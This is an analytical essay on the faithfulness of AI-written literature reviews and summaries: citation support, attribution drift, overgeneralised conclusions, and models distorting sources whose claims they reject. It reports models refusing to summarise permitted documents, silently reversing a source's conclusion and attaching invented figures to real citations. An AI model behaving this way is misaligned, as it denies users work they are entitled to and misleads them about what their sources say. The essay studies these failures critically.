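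The scoring could also exaggerate the failures. The judge was given only the first 5,000 characters of each source when it assessed relevance, and the paper does not make clear whether the same limit applied to the factual test. If it did, an accurate claim taken from page ten of a long document would have failed, and agents that searched more deeply may have cited more long documents. The software also assigned a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which penalises a writer who meant it only for the last sentence. The judge failed any claim it was uncertain about. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but they do not report how often it agreed with human raters.

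The sample sizes are also unclear. Every success rate in the main comparison, such as 83.3% or 96.7%, is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 questions per model rather than 130. There are no counts for each search depth, so Claude Opus 4.6's 80.0% at two calls could be four out of only five pairs, and GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 out of 14. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the steady decline across seven depths in both models, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The questions also called for general web research, so the rates may not apply to reviews of scientific papers.

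### Where errors enter an agent

Hirsch and colleagues examined three open-source deep research systems to find where the errors begin. Each system consists of LLM agents that pass text to one another. In the best of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, a planner drafts an outline, a searcher condenses the pages it retrieves, a researcher writes cited notes from the results, and an orchestrator turns the notes into the final report. The orchestrator may work only from another model's account of a page, without ever receiving the original.

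Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's output with the text that agent had received, instead of comparing the report with hundreds of documents. An LLM judge looked for passages in the input that supported a given sentence. If it found too little support, the error was a hallucination. If the support came from input that had no citation, the error was reliance on uncited input. If the input had citations but the sentence had none, the error was an uncited output. If the sentence had only some of the citations it needed, the error was insufficient citation. When a sentence in the final report failed, the software traced it back through the agents until it found an error.

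| System | Model that assembles the report | Citation recall | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | GPT-5.2 | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | GPT-5 | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | gpt-oss-20b | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Most of the errors in AI-Q's and MS-Agent's reports were citation errors. The orchestrator's claims usually had a basis, but it lost the citation or attached an incomplete set. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to its own internal notes, which are meaningless to a reader. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a standard measure of quality, so a high score does not guarantee that the cited sources support the claims.

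Agents made few errors when they worked with one document at a time, but many more when they combined several. Only 3.8% of the snippets that AI-Q's searcher extracted had errors, as did 0.9% of MS-Agent's page summaries. In AI-Q, errors appeared in 62.0% of sampled sentences from the searcher's summaries of several pages and 70.8% of those from the researcher's notes. The researcher ran on a small model, which may also have contributed to its errors.

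AI-Q's researcher made many mistakes but accounted for only 14.8% of the errors in the final reports, partly because many of its notes never reached them. The tracing method also works backwards from the report and stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation for it, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% attributed to the orchestrator is therefore the share of errors that a perfect orchestrator would not have made, though some of those sentences would still have been false.

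An error can also pass through several agents that each do their job correctly. In one case, AI-Q's search tool summarised some articles about a new US Space Force office that coordinates activity near the Moon. It added that the office would feed its tracking data into shared databases, which was not in any of the articles. The researcher agent repeated this claim with links to the articles, and the orchestrator accurately reported the researcher's note. The reader got an invented plan with three citations to real news stories. In another case, the researcher agent invented a set of software commands. The orchestrator reduced them to a vague recommendation, which made the error harder to spot, and kept the citation to the official documentation.

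Hirsch and colleagues separately tested two simple changes to AI-Q: telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations, and giving it raw snippets in place of the researcher's notes. In a larger test of 50 questions, each change raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70%, although the standard errors were three to four points. After the first change, the researcher's share of the remaining errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%, as one would expect if the orchestrator's errors had previously kept some of the researcher's from being detected.

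Small differences between agents mean little, because the judge's labels matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences and the error-tracing covered only 20 questions.

In the same 50-question test, AI-Q had a citation precision of 87.6% before any changes. GPT-5.2, the model behind AI-Q's orchestrator, scored only 59% on Onweller and colleagues' factual test, although both teams took questions from the same benchmark. The agents were different, but the scoring rules probably explain a good part of the gap, and a support rate means little unless readers know how it was scored.

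### Newer models

The models in these two studies date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Later work has begun to look for quotations as well as links. *Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026) tests whether models can back their clinical claims with exact quotations. It checks whether each claim has a citation, whether the quoted words appear in the source, and whether those words alone fully support the claim. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, from November, checks every quotation that a tool reports against its source. A quotation is much quicker to check than a whole paper, but even an exact one may not support the sentence it accompanies.

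Both set-ups differ too much from the earlier ones to show how far support rates have improved. Onweller and colleagues measured the effect of search depth in only two models, and the effect may be smaller in those models' successors. The experiment would be worth repeating with scientific papers, complete source texts and reported sample sizes.

### How often human authors get it wrong

Researchers misreport their sources too. Studies of the problem call any assertion credited to a source a "quotation", even if it is paraphrased. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) combined 15 studies and estimated that 14.5% of quotations in the medical literature are wrong (95% confidence interval 10.5% to 18.6%).

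About 65% of these errors were major, meaning that the source contradicted the assertion, was unrelated to it or failed to back it up. One article cited a paper for the claim that alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer, but the paper was about treatment and did not mention causes. The other errors were minor, such as writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Mogull counted secondary citations separately, at 10.4%.

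Earlier reviews had put the error rate at 20% to 25%, partly because many studies divided the number of errors by the number of references rather than the number of quotations. In the studies that kept count, articles used each reference about 1.66 times on average. At that ratio, 100 references support 166 quotations, so 20 errors are a rate of 12% rather than 20%. Most of the studies had not reported the number of quotations, so Mogull estimated it from this ratio.

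Baethge and Jergas analyzed about 32,000 quotations from 46 newer and older studies and found that 16.9% were wrong and 8.0% had major errors. The 16.9% includes secondary citations where the original studies had counted them as errors. The error rate had not improved in about 40 years. It was 21.5% in studies that supplied enough data to calculate it directly and 12.7% in those where Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations, so the true rate may be higher than 16.9%. Some authors probably never read what they cite. Samsonau points to a 2003 analysis by Simkin and Roychowdhury, who traced misprints from one reference list to the next and concluded that authors copy 70% to 90% of citations without reading the original.

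Compared with these human figures, the failure rates of the frontier models in Onweller and colleagues' study look much worse, at 23% to 61% of pairs. AI-Q's precision implies a failure rate of about 12%, close to the human one. Neither comparison is fair, because the journal articles had been revised and peer reviewed, while the agents' reports were unedited first drafts. The human studies also mostly used people to check claims against scientific papers, while the agent studies used LLM judges that mostly read web pages. None of the human studies that Baethge and Jergas reviewed counted claims that lacked a needed citation, which was a common fault in AI-Q's reports.

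In a fair test, researchers and AI systems would write about the same questions with access to the same papers, and their texts would get the same amount of editing. Raters who didn't know which texts were AI-written would then check each claim-citation pair against the full source, with one rule for minor errors and another for secondary citations, and report missing citations separately. The texts should be literature reviews, because most of the studies of human authors looked at original research articles, and authors may cite differently when their main task is to summarise other people's work.

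## Giving authors views they do not hold

A checker who finds the cited sentence in the right paper may still approve a false citation, because the sentence may be a refuted hypothesis or someone else's finding rather than the author's view. Philosophers, for example, state objections to answer them, and may spend pages making an opponent's thesis as persuasive as possible before attacking it.

Authors also change their minds. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that mental states are functional states, similar to the states of a computer program, and later became a leading critic of that theory. A review that cites the early papers for Putnam's settled view is wrong, and checking those papers would not reveal the error.

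Take an invented paper on lying, by a philosopher called Okafor, that contains this passage:

> Lying is wrong even when it does no harm. Even a lie nobody discovers wrongs the person deceived, who has lost the chance to act on the truth.

An AI system reviewing the literature writes, "Okafor argues that a lie nobody discovers wrongs no one." The last seven words appear word for word in the paper, so a search for matching text would confirm the citation. But Okafor raises the point only to reject it. An accurate version would be "Okafor considers the objection that a lie nobody discovers wrongs no one, and replies that the person deceived still loses something."

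Few people would make this mistake if they could see all three sentences. In a real paper, though, the objection can run for two pages after "a critic may reply" and may read like the author's own argument. Retrieval systems usually cut papers into short passages, so the model may receive a paragraph from the middle of the objection without the words that introduced it. Rashkin and colleagues' "according to this source" test fails in the same way if the checker reads only the matching passage.

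### Four kinds of error

A summary can misreport a view in at least four ways. The invented examples below all start from the sentence "Senator Ruiz told the committee that the app harms children."

| Error | Faulty summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Ruiz told the committee that the app does not harm children. | The claim became its opposite. |
| Loss of the speaker | The app harms children. | An opinion became a fact. |
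| Wrong speaker | The committee found that the app harms children. | Someone else got the view. |
| Added intention | Hoping to win over parents, Ruiz told the committee that the app harms children. | The speaker acquired a motive. |

A summary that reverses an author's view or credits it to someone else is false. If a summary instead states the view as fact, the view may happen to be true, and if it adds a motive the author never stated, the motive may be a good guess. A reader who knows the subject can easily miss both of these errors.

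Authors are well placed to notice when someone credits them with a view they never expressed. Bednar (2025), in *GenAI summaries of articles*, lists 39 errors from ChatGPT's summaries of seven articles and five books, including Bednar's own *The Socio-Technical Toolbox*. ChatGPT credited that book with a technique called "Analysis One", which Bednar traces to books by Peter Checkland and co-authors. It also cited page 88 for the view that AI is prone to bias and may miss the human context, but that page is about a variance matrix. In another summary, ChatGPT cited page 115 of a 2006 book by Checkland and Poulter for a discussion of the proper use of AI, but that page does not mention AI.

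ChatGPT did not have the text of Checkland's books and evidently worked from memory. But Bednar had pasted in the seven articles, and their summaries also contained errors. One credited Strielkina and colleagues with a warning about hacked heart-pacing devices that Bednar traces to a 2014 Reuters report. Not every error on the list gives an author a view they do not hold. In at least one case, the author did discuss the point, but on a different page. Bednar chose the examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

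### Attribution drift

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) use the term "attribution drift" for the loss of a claim's speaker. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM on a task that a reporter might set, which was to answer questions from a collection of 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. NotebookLM is a Google product that answers from documents the user uploads and cites them. The five questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to the details of particular court cases. The tools received 10, 100 or all 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which could take at most 100.

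One of the researchers checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence and found errors in 12 of them. NotebookLM made errors in two of its 15 answers, while the other two tools each made errors in 40% of theirs. Hardly any of the errors were wrong names or numbers. The tools turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into a plain statement about TikTok's dangers, and presented concerns quoted in a news article as their own assertions. Phrases such as "is seen as" did not solve the problem, because the reader still could not tell who held that view.

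The tools also added intentions, describing an article as "written for a general audience" and a filing as "intended for legal practitioners" when neither document specified its readers. Counting these as errors seems strict, since it is easy to guess who reads legal filings. More seriously, ChatGPT described a possible ban as American lawmakers' response to Chinese policy, a motive that the cited document did not mention.

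The study covered one topic, with one annotator and tools from the summer of 2025, so it cannot show how often attribution drift happens now. It also does not count drift separately from other errors. Drift would be especially harmful in a literature review, where readers need to know whether a claim is one researcher's suggestion or something the field accepts. Dropping "Smith suggests" also makes the claim sound more certain.

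Hagar and colleagues recommend checking interpretation as rigorously as fact. They ask whether the document makes this argument or only mentions the topic, and who exactly made the claim. These questions would suit a literature review just as well.

### When the source contradicts what the model has learned

Some errors come less from careless reading than from the content of the claim. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models report a claim less faithfully when it conflicts with what they learned in training. They built 940 pairs of short documents, each written like the announcement of a large study by several institutions. The documents in each pair differed only in their main claim. In one pair, one document concluded that infants should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden death, and the other that infants sleep most safely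 on their stomachs.

The researchers asked 22 versions of various models to summarise each document in one sentence. Another LLM then judged whether the summary reported the claim as written. A summary that did so still counted as faithful if it separately noted that the claim might be false.

Their main measure is the share of summaries that are faithful when the model accepts the document's claim, minus the share when the model rejects it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised 99.0% of the documents whose claims it accepted and 66.7% of those whose claims it rejected. This gap of 32.3 percentage points was the largest with the plain request. The smallest was 3.8 points, for a small version of Tulu 3, an open-weight model, that had been through only the first stage of later training, without safety examples. Bigger models tended to have bigger gaps. Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 points with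 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and 26.1 points with 70 billion.

The average gap varied widely by topic. It was 30.7 points for documents about health, scientific misinformation and social stereotypes, and 16.8 for mathematics and plain facts. For contested questions in history, politics and science, it was about zero, presumably because the models had no firm beliefs about them. That is fairly reassuring for literature reviews, since most scholarly disputes are of this last kind.

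### Silent reversals and open refusals

The gap counts all failures equally, although readers can notice some much more easily than others. The next table covers only the 386 documents with unacceptable claims about health, scientific misinformation or stereotypes. The last column includes summaries that hedged the claim, called it false, added a correction or recast the document as fiction.

| Model | Reported the claim | Silently reported the opposite | Refused to summarise | Softened, labelled or otherwise changed it |
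|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B before preference training | 90.9% | 6.2% | 0% | 2.9% |
| Tulu 3 70B after preference training | 36.3% | 46.9% | 0% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 14.5% | 1.3% | 23.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.0% | 1.3% | 46.6% | 10.1% |

The worst of these errors for a reader is a summary that reverses a document's conclusion without any sign of the change. One document concluded that same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children, but GPT-4o summarised it as finding no evidence of harm. A researcher looking for studies to criticise would have mistaken this one for a study that supported their own view.

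Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely gave authors views they do not hold, although it had the largest gap between topics. It faithfully summarised 87.5% of the documents with false health and science claims, but only 25.2% of those with claims about social groups. More than half of its failures across the whole test were refusals. A refusal is annoying for a historian of racism, for example, but the historian knows that the summary is missing.

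Zahraei and colleagues traced the problem through the later stages of training, using models whose developers had released the intermediate versions. A model first learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it then learns from pairs of answers, one of them marked as better. This second stage raised the gap in all four models they followed:

- Tulu 3 8B: from 6.3 to 26.1 points
- Tulu 3 70B: from 4.2 to 31.2 points
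- OLMo 3 7B: from 5.0 to 11.3 points
- OLMo 3 32B: from 12.3 to 24.7 points

A final stage, which rewards correct answers to checkable problems, never came close to undoing the increase.

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that preference data mark faithful summaries of harmful texts as the worse answers, and that models generalize too broadly from those labels. When they retrained a model without the safety examples, the gap on safety-related documents fell from 40.4 to 32.9 points, but the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2. Safety examples therefore explain only part of the problem. When they reran preference training on another model with faithful summaries marked as better, its gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They did not measure whether that model became less safe in other ways.

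### Attempts to fix it with instructions

To keep summaries faithful to the source, Zahraei and colleagues instructed models to report only what the document states, without adding their own knowledge, opinions or judgement. This helped some models a lot. The share of unacceptable claims that GPT-4o summarised faithfully rose from 78.6% to 96.1%, and DeepSeek-V3's share rose from 83.2% to 97.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved only from 66.7% to 75.5%, and four of the fifteen models tested got worse.

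Such an instruction can backfire, as it did with Gemma 3 12B, one of the four models. Without the instruction, the model had often reported an offensive claim and added a separate note disagreeing with it. The instruction ruled out such notes, and the share of faithful summaries of claims about social groups fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. Even GPT-4o sometimes did not follow the instruction. Given a document claiming that radiation kills immediately at any dose, it wrote that experts had found evidence "refuting" the claim.

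Asking the models to reason step by step before summarising made several of them less faithful. Claude Sonnet 4.6's faithfulness dropped to 42.4% on claims it accepted. On claims it rejected, it dropped to 10.3%, often because Claude described the document as fabricated, satirical or hypothetical. The scoring counts these descriptions as failures, but Claude was right that the documents were fabricated. They announced huge studies but gave no data, so a human reviewer would have good reason to be suspicious of them.

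The scoring was also strict about attribution. If a document presented a claim as confirmed, a summary that introduced it with "according to the document" could count as hedging, and so as unfaithful. But that phrase tells readers whose claim it is, which the tools in the TikTok study failed to do. Some of the summaries that Zahraei and colleagues counted as failures may therefore have attributed the claims correctly.

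A test on real text used 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Given a plain request, seven models misreported between 37.2% and 45.7% of the posts, mostly by hedging. Only two of 4,592 responses, with and without step-by-step reasoning, silently reversed a post's claim. The test had no matching posts that made true claims, so it cannot show how much of the hedging came from disagreement.

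Research papers differ from both kinds of text in that they present data, hedge many of their claims, and seldom say anything obviously false. The effect seems most likely to matter when a review covers discredited research or a new result that contradicts textbooks. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the study. A better test for literature reviews would use real abstracts, each paired with a version in which the main finding is reversed.

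### Whether to report a false claim as written

Zahraei and colleagues assume that a summary of a document that makes a false claim should include that claim, though many people would hesitate to agree.

1. Someone who asks for a summary of a source wants to know what its author claims, which is a different question from whether the claim is true.
2. If the summary silently corrects the claim, readers will believe that the author made the corrected claim.
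3. Readers cannot judge, cite or rebut an author's position unless they know what it is.
4. The model may be wrong about which claims are false, and a silent correction hides its mistake.
5. A summariser should therefore report the claim as written and credit it to its author.

The first step limits the argument to questions about sources. A person who asks whether to drink bleach wants advice, and Zahraei and colleagues agree that a model should intervene there. The fourth step matters especially in science, where an important new finding may contradict everything in a model's training text. A summariser that "corrects" the finding would remove what the reader needed to learn.

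The main objection is that repeating a false claim spreads it. People tend to find a statement more believable the more often they encounter it, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A fluent AI summary of a bad vaccine study may reach far more people than the study did, including many who will never read the original.

A summary can report a dubious claim and warn the reader about it in a separate, visible note. One model in the study did this with a document claiming that the MMR vaccine causes autism. It attributed this claim to the document, then added in brackets that the claim contradicts established scientific evidence. The reader learns what the document claims and why to doubt it, and can also see if the note is mistaken.

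This answers most of the objection, though someone may still copy the summary and leave out the note. In a literature review, it is safer to put the warning in the same sentence, as in "In a paper that the journal later retracted, the authors claimed that...". This might score lower under Zahraei and colleagues' scheme because it inserts a judgement, but human reviewers often, and rightly, write such sentences. Readers must be able to tell the authors' claim from the reviewer's verdict on it.

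### A wrong summary beside the paper

Readers are more likely to see a false account of a paper when the publisher prints it on the same page. In September 2024 Madison Williams-Hoffman, a doctoral student, published a first article as lead author in the *Journal of Environmental Radioactivity*, on radioactive particles left on the seabed by Britain's 1950s atomic tests off Western Australia. In March 2025 Williams-Hoffman found AI-generated questions and answers below the abstract, according to Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025).

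One answer put the number of measurements at three, but the team had made 51. The AI had apparently confused the study's methods with those of earlier research cited in the paper. This wrong-speaker error concerned a method rather than an opinion, and it made a sound study look worthless. Williams-Hoffman said three measurements could not have supported the conclusions, and that a paper in the field with only three samples would deserve to be thrown out.

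Nobody had told Williams-Hoffman about the feature, so it is unclear how long the error had been online. The correction took several weeks and many messages. The publisher, Elsevier, later deleted the whole section, again without telling the author. A colleague who studies bushfires had complained about similar mistakes in an AI summary of another paper, and the journal never replied.

Elsevier told Times Higher Education that the feature was a short test, run "with human oversight", and that it had ended. A spokeswoman said the answers were clearly labelled as AI, linked to their sources and invited users to rate them. These measures left readers to catch errors, though they would have had little reason to doubt a plausible number. The author could have spotted the mistake immediately but had no easy way to correct it.

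Elsevier has continued to offer AI summaries. In August 2025 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij noticed links to them while reading a paper on ScienceDirect, Elsevier's article platform, and wrote to ask whether authors had consented. She published the correspondence in *AI slop and the destruction of knowledge* (van Rooij, 2025). On its help page, *AI on ScienceDirect*, Elsevier advises users to check the references, compare the output with other reliable sources and, if possible, consult experts.

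### The debate over PhilLit

Philosophy is a hard test for AI reviewers because philosophers devote so much of their writing to explaining views they reject. PhilLit, a free tool that runs on Claude, writes an overview of 3,000 to 4,000 words on a philosophical topic, with an annotated bibliography. *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?*, by its developers Himmelreich and Meyer, introduced the tool in February 2026 on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. PhilLit searches academic databases, checks every title, author, journal and page range against their records, and deletes any detail it cannot confirm.

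These checks deal with fabricated references, but they can't establish whether the overview reports Okafor's view correctly. Himmelreich and Meyer say that a good review must be accurate in interpretation as well as in bibliographic details, and that how well PhilLit does this is largely an empirical question. They planned two studies in which philosophers would assess reviews, including some on topics those philosophers already knew well.

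PhilLit searches the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* and *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, where experts explain who holds what, which may help it attribute views correctly. But a book review mixes the author's position with the reviewer's reconstruction of it and objections to it, so a model that reads only the review could easily credit one person's words to the other. One commenter asked whether the tool could read books and articles behind paywalls. A model limited to abstracts could also misattribute views, because it would seldom see the objections an author considers, let alone the replies.

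Most of the 75 comments were about other things. Alexei Kazakov compared the tool to a machine that reads novels for a novelist, and argued that reading is one of the joys of the work. David Wallace replied that philosophers should do the reading themselves if the aim of their research is to become better people, but should judge AI by its results, as cancer researchers would, if the aim is to increase collective understanding. A commenter writing as Jr Phil Prof called this a false dichotomy, because increasing understanding takes people who have cultivated intellectual virtues. Others disagreed about whether the tool would help philosophers choose what to read or encourage them to cite papers they had never opened.

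Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers’ Discussion of AI* describes how a reader then asked ChatGPT to predict the comments and compare its prediction with what people had written. ChatGPT predicted that philosophers would worry about "subtle mischaracterizations of positions". The prediction was sensible, but the commenters paid the issue little attention. ChatGPT's summary of the thread also showed mild attribution drift. It credited "defenders" of AI with the argument about the purpose of philosophy, although Wallace had introduced it and a later commenter, Eric Steinhart, had credited Wallace by name.

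## Conclusions broader than the study's own

A review can attribute a finding correctly and still apply it to people the study didn't include. The scope of a finding is the people, time, setting, dose and outcome to which it applies. In one trial, patients having a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis took either aspirin or enoxaparin to prevent blood clots. Clots that caused symptoms within 90 days were more common with aspirin. The trial doesn't show what would happen after surgery for a broken hip, in the sixth month, or at other doses. When LLaMA 3.3 summarised the abstract for Peters and Chin-Yee, it wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" in preventing these clots after a hip or knee replacement, in a sentence that omitted both osteoarthritis and the 90-day limit.

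A finding with a narrow scope can still rest on strong evidence. In *CalBrief* (2026), a pilot test in which models brief readers on small sets of papers, annotators mark a conclusion down if the evidence is partial or contested even within the scope of what the researchers measured, but not merely because that scope is narrow. Restoring the missing details would therefore fix the sentence about clots. Adding "may" would make the claim less confident but leave it just as broad.

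### Three shifts in wording

Peters and Chin-Yee look for three kinds of broadening. One is a shift from a particular group, or a stated share of it, to a whole category. Linguists call a sentence such as "children like sweets" a generic. It is in the present tense, has no quantifier such as "many" or "75%", and could mean some, most or all children. According to one abstract, exposure to disinformation "had strong detrimental effects on participants' climate change beliefs". ChatGPT-4 wrote that it "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change", which turned a result about the participants into a claim about people in general.

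A summary can also broaden a conclusion by changing the past tense to the present, which implies that what happened in a sample applies beyond it today. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature atrial contractions (a kind of early heartbeat) than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5's summary was that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.

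The remaining shift is from description to recommendation. A study of heart patients described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet in secondary prevention", which means preventing further illness in people who already have the disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach". The study's wording was already close to a recommendation, so the main addition is "preferred".

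These categories overlap because a generic is in the present tense by definition. Peters and Chin-Yee break down eight sets of results from the older models by type of shift. In all eight, the number of summaries they count as overgeneralised equals the number that moved from past to present tense. The headline rates are therefore in effect rates of tense change, although many of those summaries also lost a group or a quantity. New recommendations were rare, at one to ten per 200 summaries.

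### The experiment

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 200 abstracts, half from four leading medical journals, including *The Lancet*, and half from four multidisciplinary journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. Ten models produced 4,300 summaries of them, and some also produced 600 summaries of 100 full-length clinical articles. For the abstracts, the researchers used three prompts: a plain request, a request to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, and a request not to introduce any inaccuracies.

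Two experts then classified each text's conclusions as restricted or generalised. A third researcher, who did not know which texts were summaries, classified 100 of the texts and largely agreed with them. Peters and Chin-Yee report this kind of blinding only for the third researcher.

The table shows what share of the summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained at least one broad conclusion. Twenty percent of the abstracts themselves contained one.

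| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |

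Models also narrowed claims, but much less often. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the claims of 48 abstracts and narrowed those of three.

After adjusting for prompts and settings, Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference from the original abstracts for GPT-3.5 or any of the three Claude models. They recommend Claude for summarising science partly for this reason. The figures for Claude 2 support this recommendation, but Claude 3.7 doubled the share of broad conclusions, from 20% to 40%. It broadened the conclusions of 22 abstracts and narrowed those of two. If it were equally likely to do either, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 20,000 tries. The adjusted estimates are much less certain for models the researchers used only through a website, including Claude 3.7, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that this model kept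 to the scope of its sources.

ChatGPT-4.5 scored 41%, one summary more than Claude 3.7, yet it is among the six models whose summaries Peters and Chin-Yee list as significantly broader than the abstracts. With a p-value of 0.047, it would not be on the list if they had applied the stricter threshold of 0.025 that they set to allow for multiple tests.

Newer models mostly did worse than older ones, including within the Claude family. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models learn to write confident, widely applicable answers because the people who rate answers during training prefer them. They note that ChatGPT-4.5, which did better than most of the new models, was still a research preview, and they would expect an unfinished model to overgeneralise less. This is weak evidence for their explanation because it comes from only one model.

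They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0, the most predictable setting, than at 0.7, though other evidence conflicts with this.

In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Patricia Thaine, co-founder of Private AI, called for tests of which types of scientific claim are most prone to overgeneralisation. The published counts provide part of an answer. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 had broad conclusions, and only 20 of those were medical, so 88 of the 100 multidisciplinary abstracts were already broad before they were summarised. The same subtraction for the four older models (the newer ones summarised only medical texts) gives between 83 and 91 broad multidisciplinary summaries per model under the plain request. Nearly all the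 broadening was therefore in medicine, where leading journals prefer the past tense. A text that is already broad can't become broader on this measure, so the models may have stretched claims in the other abstracts without the researchers counting it.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on models from late 2025 or 2026. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same kinds of broad claim did not reliably appear. Grawitch calls this single-article test anecdotal, but it is a reason not to assume the percentages in the table hold for current models.

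### What "five times more likely" means

Several of the study's main results are odds ratios, which are easy to mistake for ratios of percentages. Odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion and 80 did not, so the odds were 20/80, or 0.25. For LLaMA 3.3's summaries under the plain request, the odds were 89/11, or about 8.1. Dividing 8.1 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of about 32. The ratio is 39 in Peters and Chin-Yee's fitted model, which adjusts for prompts and settings.

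Broad conclusions appeared in 89% of LLaMA's summaries, 4.45 times the comparison rate of 20%. The researchers describe them as 39 times more likely, but no model could have exceeded five times the comparison rate, because five times 20% is 100%.

The comparison with human writers needs the same care. *NEJM Journal Watch* publishes experts' short summaries of medical research for doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee compared its summaries of the 100 clinical articles with 600 from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and found an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Utrecht University reported this as "nearly five times as likely" in its statement about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*.

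The odds ratio of 4.85 corresponds to a different ratio of frequencies depending on how often the human writers drew broad conclusions. The next table shows the results for three hypothetical rates for the human writers.

| Human summaries with a broad conclusion | AI summaries with a broad conclusion | Times as common |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 55% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 83% | 1.7 |

"Five times as likely" is roughly right only if the human writers hardly ever made broad claims. The gap is still large at the higher baseline rates, and it varied a lot by model. The odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo accessed through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

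The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. Doctors wrote them for other doctors, though, which makes them a demanding comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee expect press officers and marketing departments, who have more reason to hype a result, to overgeneralise more often.

### Asking for accuracy

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made most of them more likely to draw conclusions broader than the study's own. Across the models, the odds of such a conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with the plain request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek changed most, with the share of its medical summaries containing broad conclusions rising from 46% to 87%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share fell from 31% to 24%. The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference overall, although it raised DeepSeek's share by 22 percentage points and lowered LLaMA 3.3's by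 13.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who try not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop thinking of one, but they stress that nobody has tested this in language models. Another possible explanation is length. A summary counts as overgeneralised if it contains even one broad sentence, so if the request for accuracy led to longer summaries, they had more chances to include one. The study's statistical model does not adjust for length.

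The result also comes from a single, vaguely worded prompt. In the study of claims that models reject, telling GPT-4o to report only what the document states made it considerably more faithful. That study tested whether summaries kept the main claim, not whether they kept its scope, but it suggests that requests for accuracy don't always backfire. Peters and Chin-Yee propose that developers instruct models to report results in the past tense, but they did not test this. It might work even better to ask for the details that summaries tend to omit: who took part, for how long, at what dose, and compared with what.

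### Whether broader wording is an error

Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether summaries were faithful to their sources, not whether they were true. They accept that good evidence can justify a generic claim, and that members of the public want to know what a result means for them now. Utrecht University went beyond the study's own conclusion when it announced that the models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, which confuses faithfulness with truth. The 73% is the net share of medical abstracts whose conclusions LLaMA 3.3 broadened when asked to avoid inaccuracies.

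The present tense can be only a matter of style. DeepSeek wrote, "The study concluded that bariatric surgery is associated with" fewer obesity-related cancers and cancer deaths than nonsurgical care in adults with obesity. The abstract had "was associated". Peters and Chin-Yee give this as an example of broadening, but the sentence keeps the patients and the comparison and credits the finding to the study, so it would mislead few readers.

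Another of DeepSeek's summaries is more worrying. A study of a vein operation for patients with severely blocked leg arteries reported that the procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" when the usual surgery was not an option. DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option". Surgeons can complete an operation successfully without helping the patient, so calling it effective requires separate evidence. A count that gives both summaries the same weight cannot show how often models mislead readers.

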